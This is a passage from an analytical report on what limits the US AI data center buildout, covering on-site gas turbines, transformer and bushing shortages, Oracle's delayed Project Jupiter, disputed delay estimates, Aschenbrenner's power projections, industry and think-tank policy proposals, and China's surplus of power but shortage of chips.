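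Google had been the most reluctant of the large companies to generate power from gas on site. It is now installing 930 MW of aeroderivative turbines, which are based on jet engines, at a campus in Armstrong County, Texas. In Wyoming it plans to combine 900 MW of fuel cells with more than 1 GW of large Mitsubishi turbines.

Buyers can get power sooner by paying more. Small turbines can be running 18 to 24 months after the order, compared with 36 to 48 months for large combined-cycle plants. In a handful of government examples that Epoch AI found, aeroderivative turbines cost over 50% more than combined-cycle plants.

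Some buyers get turbines second-hand from projects that failed after placing firm orders, and a market for these turbines is starting to form. Resale doesn't increase the number of turbines, but it moves them to sites that can use them.

These ways round the queue favor companies that already have money. Suppliers of on-site power equipment commonly ask for 10% to 15% in advance to hold a place. A small developer may need a customer's contract before a lender will pay the deposit. But the customer wants a credible delivery date before signing, and the developer can't offer one until the deposit is paid. Hyperscalers can pay from their own funds, so shortages may affect who builds data centers more than how many are built.

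The equipment on order has so far produced little electricity. SemiAnalysis counts 75 GW of firm orders, including about 20 GW placed in the second quarter of 2026, but it expects on-site power to supply only about 3 GW of US IT capacity by the end of the year.

An off-grid site needs spare generators, so the 75 GW and the 3 GW are not directly comparable. At OpenAI's Shackelford County campus, the 4.25 MW engines total over 2.1 GW, for 1.4 GW of IT capacity. At that ratio, 75 GW of generators would supply about 50 GW of computers, and 3 GW is 6% of that.

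Much of the gap is due to timing, since equipment ordered in the spring of 2026 could hardly be running by December. Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site capacity to more than double every year for several years. If it doubled each year from 3 GW at the end of 2026, it would reach 12 GW at the end of 2028 and 48 GW at the end of 2030. Even at close to the growth they forecast, most of the equipment now on order would not power computers until the end of the decade.

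### Why transformers and switchgear are harder to avoid

A developer who cannot get a turbine can buy piston engines, but there is no comparable substitute for a transformer. Epoch AI argues that off-grid power avoids the wait for transformers and transmission lines. It does avoid the wait for equipment that connects a site to the grid, but developers must still wait for the switchgear and transformers inside the site.

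Hyperscalers ordered $900 million of electrical equipment from GE Vernova between January and October 2025, compared with $600 million in all of 2024, Utility Dive reported.

A shortage of one component can delay a whole transformer. Many large transformers have a tap changer, a switch that adjusts the voltage, and need bushings, which insulate a conductor where it passes through a metal casing. Knuhtsen and colleagues report a three-to-five-year wait for tap-changer bushings from the manufacturer Reinhausen. Spending more on transformer factories would do little good if they could not get the bushings.

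In October 2026 GE Vernova agreed to pay $9 billion for Trench Group, which makes bushings and other high-voltage parts. The purchase secures a supplier for GE Vernova but doesn't by itself increase production. Trench's yearly revenue has doubled since April 2024, to more than €1 billion, though some of the increase may come from higher prices, so output has probably grown more slowly. Trench expects to start making equipment for 765,000-volt lines at a new plant in North Carolina in late 2027.

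Buying from Chinese manufacturers is a quicker way to increase American supply. Knuhtsen and colleagues believe that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, uses transformers or circuit breakers from the Chinese firm Sieyuan, and say that several US companies now broker sales for Chinese makers. These imports add to the equipment available to American buyers, but they expose projects to tariffs and trade disputes.

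Ordering early also helps. A data center can take more than four years from land purchase to completion, so a transformer with a three-year lead time need not delay it if the developer orders at the start. Hyperscalers now order while they are still planning a site. Paying for equipment before getting permits is risky, but a developer with several sites can send the transformer elsewhere if a permit fails. Long lead times therefore mainly hurt developers who order late or have only one site. Most critical items still take over a year to arrive, though Knuhtsen and colleagues say that waits have stabilized somewhat.

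### Project Jupiter

Oracle's Project Jupiter in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, has been delayed even though it has money and a customer. The campus is to provide OpenAI with 1.3 GW of IT capacity, powered by gas on site. Knuhtsen and colleagues reconstructed the delays from state and federal filings.

The original plan had two gas plants, each designed to emit just under the 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year that would trigger a federal review, which can add years. New Mexico's environment department found that the two could emit up to 521 and 388 tons, and doubted that it could enforce the lower limits. In March 2026, after receiving about 7,155 comments, it postponed its decision from April to July and ordered a public hearing. The developers also had not secured all the turbines. According to one application, the choice of models would depend on "availability for purchase."

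In late April Oracle withdrew the turbine applications and applied to use Bloom Energy fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons a year. The switch avoided the need for scarce turbines and resolved the worst of the air-permit problem. But fuel cells also run on gas, and the site depended on a single pipeline that had not been built.

The pipeline company had agreed to start service on August 15, 2026. In March the state refused to let the pipeline cross state land. In April staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves interstate pipelines, objected that the project lacked clearance from the state's historic preservation office. The company failed to get the clearance in time, and in May FERC began a full review.

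As of June, Oracle was telling investors that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, while Knuhtsen and colleagues forecast that it would have no power until 2029. Oracle's schedule would require the remaining approvals and construction to go unusually fast. Oracle found a replacement for its turbines within months but had no similar replacement for the pipeline.

### The claim that half of 2026 capacity was delayed or canceled

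In April 2026 Bloomberg reported on American data centers' reliance on Chinese electrical parts. It used data from the research firm Sightline Climate, which estimated that about 12 GW of data centers were due to open in the United States that year, but only about 5 GW was under construction. Other news outlets took the gap to mean that half of the year's data centers had been delayed or canceled.

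Sightline's reasoning is sensible if its list is right, because few large data centers that crews had not started by April would open by December. The weak point is the 12 GW figure. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that Sightline probably tracks large public announcements, many of them by inexperienced developers with no equipment on order. One developer announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with 300 MW to open in 2026, but satellite images show no sign of work. Some public forecasts included 1.2 GW in 2026 from a campus in San Marcos, Texas, though its developer had promised only 50 MW that year. Removing such projects from a list makes it more accurate but does not reduce the computing power that was going to be built.

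Knuhtsen and colleagues also say that satellite images show more than 5 GW under construction at just the two largest hyperscalers. This evidence is weaker than it looks because some of those buildings may open in 2027 or later, while Sightline counted projects due in 2026.

The other evidence is that SemiAnalysis had barely changed its own forecast. Over six months, its estimate of North American capacity at the end of 2026 moved by about 1% for data centers that hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5% for those they rent. But a stable forecast can still be wrong, and outsiders cannot check SemiAnalysis's models because it does not publish them. It also sells its data to investors, so it benefits when people distrust free alternatives. It does have some record of spotting delays. In 2025 it warned clients that a Core Scientific campus in Denton, Texas, would be late, before the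 customer, CoreWeave, reported its results.

Some of the delays it describes did involve equipment. The developer of a data center for Nebius in New Jersey promised the first 50 MW in four months. Late deliveries from suppliers added two months, and installing the electrical and cooling systems added more. SemiAnalysis estimates that the full 50 MW took 10 or 11 months, which is still fast for the industry. Core Scientific blamed its delays in Denton on permits, a redesign, weather and construction problems.

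The October earnings reports also fit delays better than mass cancellation. Microsoft's small spending cut and fast cloud growth would be hard to explain if half of the industry's new capacity for the year had been canceled. Older data centers and higher prices may account for part of the growth, however.

Epoch AI's estimate of 30 GW is less useful for settling this dispute. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips sold by their rated power, then by 2.5 to account for everything else in the data center. Chips sitting in a warehouse because there is no transformer count the same as chips in use, so the estimate could keep rising even during a severe shortage of power.

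The size of the largest site is a better guide to what builders can physically do. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for IT capacity at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or about 2.3-fold growth a year. But the record holder is probably among the best-funded buyers, and could keep growing while others wait for equipment.

OpenAI's Stargate program, which includes Project Jupiter, will test whether developers can match that pace at many sites at once. In April 2026 it had 0.3 GW in operation, all in Abilene, and six more US sites under construction. Epoch AI projected that it would exceed 9 GW by 2029. To reach 9 GW by the end of that year, Stargate would have to double its capacity about every nine months.

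## How much depends on government, and what China shows

Project Jupiter's pipeline needed approvals from New Mexico and FERC that Oracle could not buy. Some people think most limits on the buildout are of this kind. Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of this argument in June 2024, in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected power to be the biggest constraint on supply and called the barriers to building in the United States "entirely self-made." He wanted exemptions from environmental review, federal authority to override utility regulators, and an industrial mobilization on the scale of a war effort.

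### Aschenbrenner's projections

Aschenbrenner estimated that the cluster that trained GPT-4 in 2022 used about 10 MW and had the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. He assumed that the largest cluster would grow tenfold every two years from there.

| Year | Computing power (H100 equivalents) | Power | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 100,000 | 100 MW | Billions of dollars |
| 2026 | 1 million | 1 GW | Tens of billions |
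| 2028 | 10 million | 10 GW | Hundreds of billions |
| 2030 | 100 million | 100 GW | More than $1 trillion |

His figures for 2026 were almost exactly right. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that xAI's Memphis campus has 1.1 million H100 equivalents and 946 MW of IT capacity, and cost $35.8 billion. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which Anthropic uses, as the largest site by IT capacity in November 2026, at 1,037 MW. If anything, his forecast of $500 billion in worldwide AI investment in 2026 was too low. The four largest hyperscalers alone plan to spend over $700 billion, though not all of it on AI.

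His power figures for later years look too high. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, slightly faster than he assumed. But the record for IT power capacity has doubled only every ten months, because newer chips do more computing per watt. If both trends continued to the end of 2028, the largest site would have the computing capacity of about 13 million H100s and need about 6 GW.

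Project Jupiter would be smaller than that. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1 million H100 equivalents there in late 2028, and SemiAnalysis doubts that the campus will have power by then. Aschenbrenner had expected companies to use any efficiency gains to do more computing rather than to reduce power use. If the largest sites stay well below 10 GW, a lack of power may be limiting their size, or companies may be spreading their chips over several campuses.

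### The argument from gas

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argued that natural gas could power clusters of this size in the United States, which many people in 2024 thought was impossible. The Marcellus and Utica shale fields, around Pennsylvania, produced about 36 billion cubic feet a day, enough to run 250 GW of combined-cycle plants. He estimated that a 100 GW cluster would need 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could drill in ten months. His own rates imply about 1,440 wells, but that adds only two months of drilling.

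He saw that turbines would be harder to get than gas, but thought 100 GW of plants would cost about $100 billion and each plant would take about two years to build. Those estimates are out of date, because a buyer who orders a large turbine now may wait five years, and prices are far above the $1,000 per kilowatt he allowed. Anthropic has taken over another firm's orders for 1.7 GW of Caterpillar gas generators for $3.4 billion, or $2,000 per kilowatt, according to Stan (2026), *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*.

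Aschenbrenner also blamed climate commitments, including those of the technology companies, for ruling out gas, but they no longer do. *How AI is powered* (2026), from the campaign group Better Data Center Project, counts 177 GW of planned on-site gas capacity for data centers, more than twice the firm orders for on-site power that SemiAnalysis has found. Many of these projects have permission to burn gas, or expect to get it, but lack the generating equipment.

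The gas plant boom of the early 2000s is another reason to doubt that regulation explains most of the problem. The United States built over 220 GW of gas plants between 2001 and 2005, according to CSIS, or about 44 GW a year. This was about three decades after Congress passed the Clean Air Act and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires environmental reviews of federal decisions. Electricity demand barely grew after 2007, so manufacturers had little reason to keep factories ready for another boom.

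Permits still affect where companies build. Epoch AI notes that xAI put gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. A company with several possible sites can avoid a slow regulator more easily than a utility that has to serve one area.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (July 2025) estimated that American AI would need at least 50 GW of power by 2028. Nearly half would go to training new models, at several sites of up to 5 GW each. Anthropic was mainly concerned about timing, because a very large data center takes up to two years to build and developers need most permits before they start. A site due to open in 2028 therefore needed its permits by 2026.

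Anthropic asked the government to lease military and Energy Department land to developers, which would avoid state and local zoning. It also wanted officials to review the environmental effects of data centers in general before anyone chose a site, and to approve some transmission lines in place of the states. It argued that the executive branch could do all this without new powers from Congress.

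Anthropic's proposals on equipment address manufacturers' fear that demand will not last. The government would guarantee loans to makers of transformers and circuit breakers. It would also promise to buy transformers, breakers and turbines for a reserve whenever prices fell below a set level. Because it would buy only when prices were low, the reserve would not take equipment from data centers during a shortage. Anthropic also asked for financial support for employers who train apprentices.

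Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, sent the White House a longer list that October. He proposed a national target of 100 GW of new generating capacity a year, about twice what the country added in 2024. He wanted Congress to expand a tax credit for chip factories to cover transformers, the steel in them, and AI data centers. He also asked for faster grid connections for data centers that can cut their use at peak times, federal money for local training programs, and a national reserve of copper, aluminum and other materials. Filling that reserve during a shortage would temporarily make the shortage worse, which Anthropic's price floor avoids.

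Lehane wrote that OpenAI's plans for the next five years would require an estimated 20% of the existing workforce in skilled trades "such as specialized electricians and mechanics." He attributed this to an analysis OpenAI had commissioned, but gave no method or number of workers. GBCA, a contractors' association, later reported instead that OpenAI needs 20% more tradespeople than now exist to reach 10 GW by 2030. In April 2026, The Washington Post's *The skilled trade shortage* again reported Lehane as saying that the expansion would employ 20% of the current workforce.

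The labor rates CSIS uses give a much lower figure. At those rates, building 10 GW of data centers and 10 GW of generation would take 110,000 worker-years, or 22,000 workers across all trades for five years. That is less than 3% of the number of US electricians. Occupying 20% of electricians for five years would take over 800,000 worker-years. OpenAI's claim could be right for a much narrower group, such as electricians who have already worked on data centers. Or the analysis may have compared five years of work with a single year's workforce, which would give 13% at CSIS's rates. As it stands, the claim is not a good reason to expect a national shortage.

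### What the think tanks proposed

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated in 2024 that AI's demand for power could grow by more than 130 GW worldwide by 2030, while total American generation was forecast to grow by only 30 GW. It recommended on-site power because new transmission lines and grid connections could take ten years. In ChinaTalk's *Energy*, Tim Fist of the institute criticized the clean-energy requirement in President Biden's January 2025 order on AI data centers. The order allowed gas with carbon capture, but Fist thought nobody could install it in time. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025.

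Researchers at RAND projected that AI could require 117 GW of power worldwide by 2028, a figure Anthropic used in its own estimate. They warned that American companies would build abroad if they could not get power at home.

CSIS has the most detailed plan for expanding the workforce. It proposes a national consortium of companies, unions and governments that would certify instructors faster, share designs for training facilities and persuade states to accept each other's licenses. In its high scenario, apprenticeship programs must grow by at least half by 2030. Because apprenticeships take years, CSIS also says the country will need immigrant workers in the meantime. Immigration is the only one of its proposals that could add many fully trained electricians before 2028.

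Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* argues for auctioning places in the queue for grid connections. Grid operators usually study requests in the order they arrive and charge little for a place, so developers file speculative requests. They have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000, and each withdrawal can force engineers to redo studies of other projects. An auction would clear out many of these requests, though it would favor the richest buyers.

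### Which policies can matter before 2028

A policy can speed up the buildout before 2028 only if it affects trained workers, existing equipment or nearly ready sites. Most federal actions so far will take longer to have an effect.

| Policy | Main effect | Before 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workforce part of the AI Action Plan, July 2025 | The Labor Department identifies priority trades, expands apprenticeships and forecasts needs | Little, except for helpers and factory assemblers |
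| Federal apprenticeship grants | More training places | Some extra help on site, few licensed electricians |
| Faster federal permits | Earlier construction starts | Some, for projects already waiting |
| New grid-connection rules | Earlier use of spare grid capacity | Possibly a lot |
| Support for transformer factories | More production | Little, because a factory takes two to three years |
| Tariffs on metals and electrical equipment | Higher costs | Immediate, but mainly on cost |
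| Immigration enforcement | Fewer workers | Immediate, mostly outside the licensed trades |
| Texas's recognition of other states' licenses | Electricians move to Texas | Immediate but local |

Federal funding for training is small. In June 2025 the Labor Department awarded states nearly $84 million for apprenticeships in all occupations, less than Meta has put into its academy. Support for transformer production has also been slow. President Biden authorized use of the Defense Production Act for transformers in 2022, but three years later OpenAI and Anthropic were still asking for loans and tax credits to expand production.

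In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centers and make federal land available. But state and local governments issue many of the permits that delay projects. Local opposition is growing rapidly, though Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* finds that many very large sites are still going ahead.

Grid rules could have a faster effect. In October 2025 the Energy Department asked FERC to take charge of connecting large power users and to write standard rules. Lehane welcomed the step and suggested building on the approach of ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid. ERCOT lets a power plant connect before crews finish upgrading the lines, if the plant agrees to shut down when the grid is full. A data center could likewise connect early by agreeing to cut its consumption.

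ERCOT has spare capacity for this. In 2024, 42% of its capacity went unused half the time, according to Works in Progress. The approach is harder for other grid operators to copy because they pay power plants for promising to be available at peak times, and plants that connect early on flexible terms lose those payments.

Tariffs work against the other policies. In 2025 the United States raised tariffs on steel and aluminum to 50% and imposed the same rate on many copper products. SemiAnalysis estimates that a data center costs $14.6 million per megawatt, excluding its computers. If electrical equipment makes up 30% of that and tariffs raise its price by 20%, the extra cost is about $880,000 per megawatt. This is less than the owner would lose if the GPUs sat idle for two months, so AI companies will usually pay it. Tariffs could slow construction more if they discourage foreign suppliers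 from selling to Americans, or raise costs for new American transformer factories that import their steel.

Immigration enforcement can stop work immediately. In September 2025, federal agents detained about 475 people, many of them South Korean, at a battery plant that Hyundai and LG were building in Georgia. Hyundai expected the plant to be delayed by at least two to three months. Some of those detained were there to install specialized equipment, work that data centers and new transformer factories also need. Enforcement probably removes fewer licensed electricians than concrete workers or roofers, so it is more likely to delay the shell of a data center than its wiring.

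In November 2025 Texas began recognizing electrician licenses from Iowa, Alabama and Arkansas, so experienced electricians who move from those states don't have to retake their tests. Cameron Dodd of the electricians' union in Austin told The Texas Tribune in April 2026 that it was too early to see the effects. The change can help a Texas site within weeks, but it does so by drawing electricians away from jobs in other states.

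### China has the power but not the chips

China is a useful test of Aschenbrenner's argument because its builders face fewer of the obstacles he describes. According to Lehane, China added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, compared with 51 GW in the United States. These figures overstate the difference in reliable power, since about 280 GW of the Chinese total was solar and 80 GW was wind. CSIS reports that PJM, the largest American grid operator, counts only 13% of solar capacity and 34% of onshore wind toward meeting peak demand, compared with 84% of coal. If we apply those percentages to both countries and treat everything else as coal, China added about 120 GW and the United States at most 20 GW, so China's lead is still about sixfold.

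China also builds faster. Construction permits there typically take three to six months, while American environmental reviews and zoning can take years, according to Anthropic. China's national government limits how many days cities can spend on permits, and local officials often skip environmental reviews. American companies built 55 miles of high-voltage transmission lines in 2023, down from an average of 1,700 miles a year in 2010–2014.

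Faster permits are only part of China's advantage. China also dominates nearly every stage of the electrical supply chain, from refining metals to making grid equipment, Latitude Media reports. The United States could therefore still be short of transformers even if it adopted China's permit deadlines.

China nevertheless has much less AI computing power. It had only three of the 60 or so largest AI data centers in July 2026 (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100 equivalents, uses 170 MW and cost $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. It has 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity and needs about 2.5 times as much power and money for the same amount of computing. Matching Colossus 2 with the same mix of Huawei chips would take about 2.3 GW, which is as much generating capacity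 as China added every two days in 2024, mostly from solar and wind.

China does not have the chips to do this at scale. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on US-China competition, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic lists cheap, abundant energy among China's strengths, but the policies it asks for in the paper concern export controls, the copying of American models and faster adoption of AI, rather than power or workers. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and would gain from tighter controls, but executives at those companies also say they are short of chips.

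China shows that plentiful power and fast construction are not enough, but they can still matter in the United States because the binding constraint can differ between the two countries at the same time. Another gigawatt of electricity is of little use to a Chinese company with no chips to use it, but it would have been very useful to Microsoft in 2025, when Nadella worried about chips sitting in inventory.

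Government policy also helps explain China's position. China lacks chips largely because of American export controls, so the US government may have influenced where AI data centers are built more through its chip policy than through its permits.

China's advantage in power will become more valuable if it gets more chips. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that through 2028 chips will matter more than energy and the United States can find enough power. But it says China would be in a strong position if the decisive advances in AI came in the 2030s. It estimates that China could make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s, or in the late 2030s if the United States strictly controlled the equipment for making them. On that timetable, transformer factories and apprenticeships started now would be too late for the data centers of 2028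 but could still affect the competition with China.
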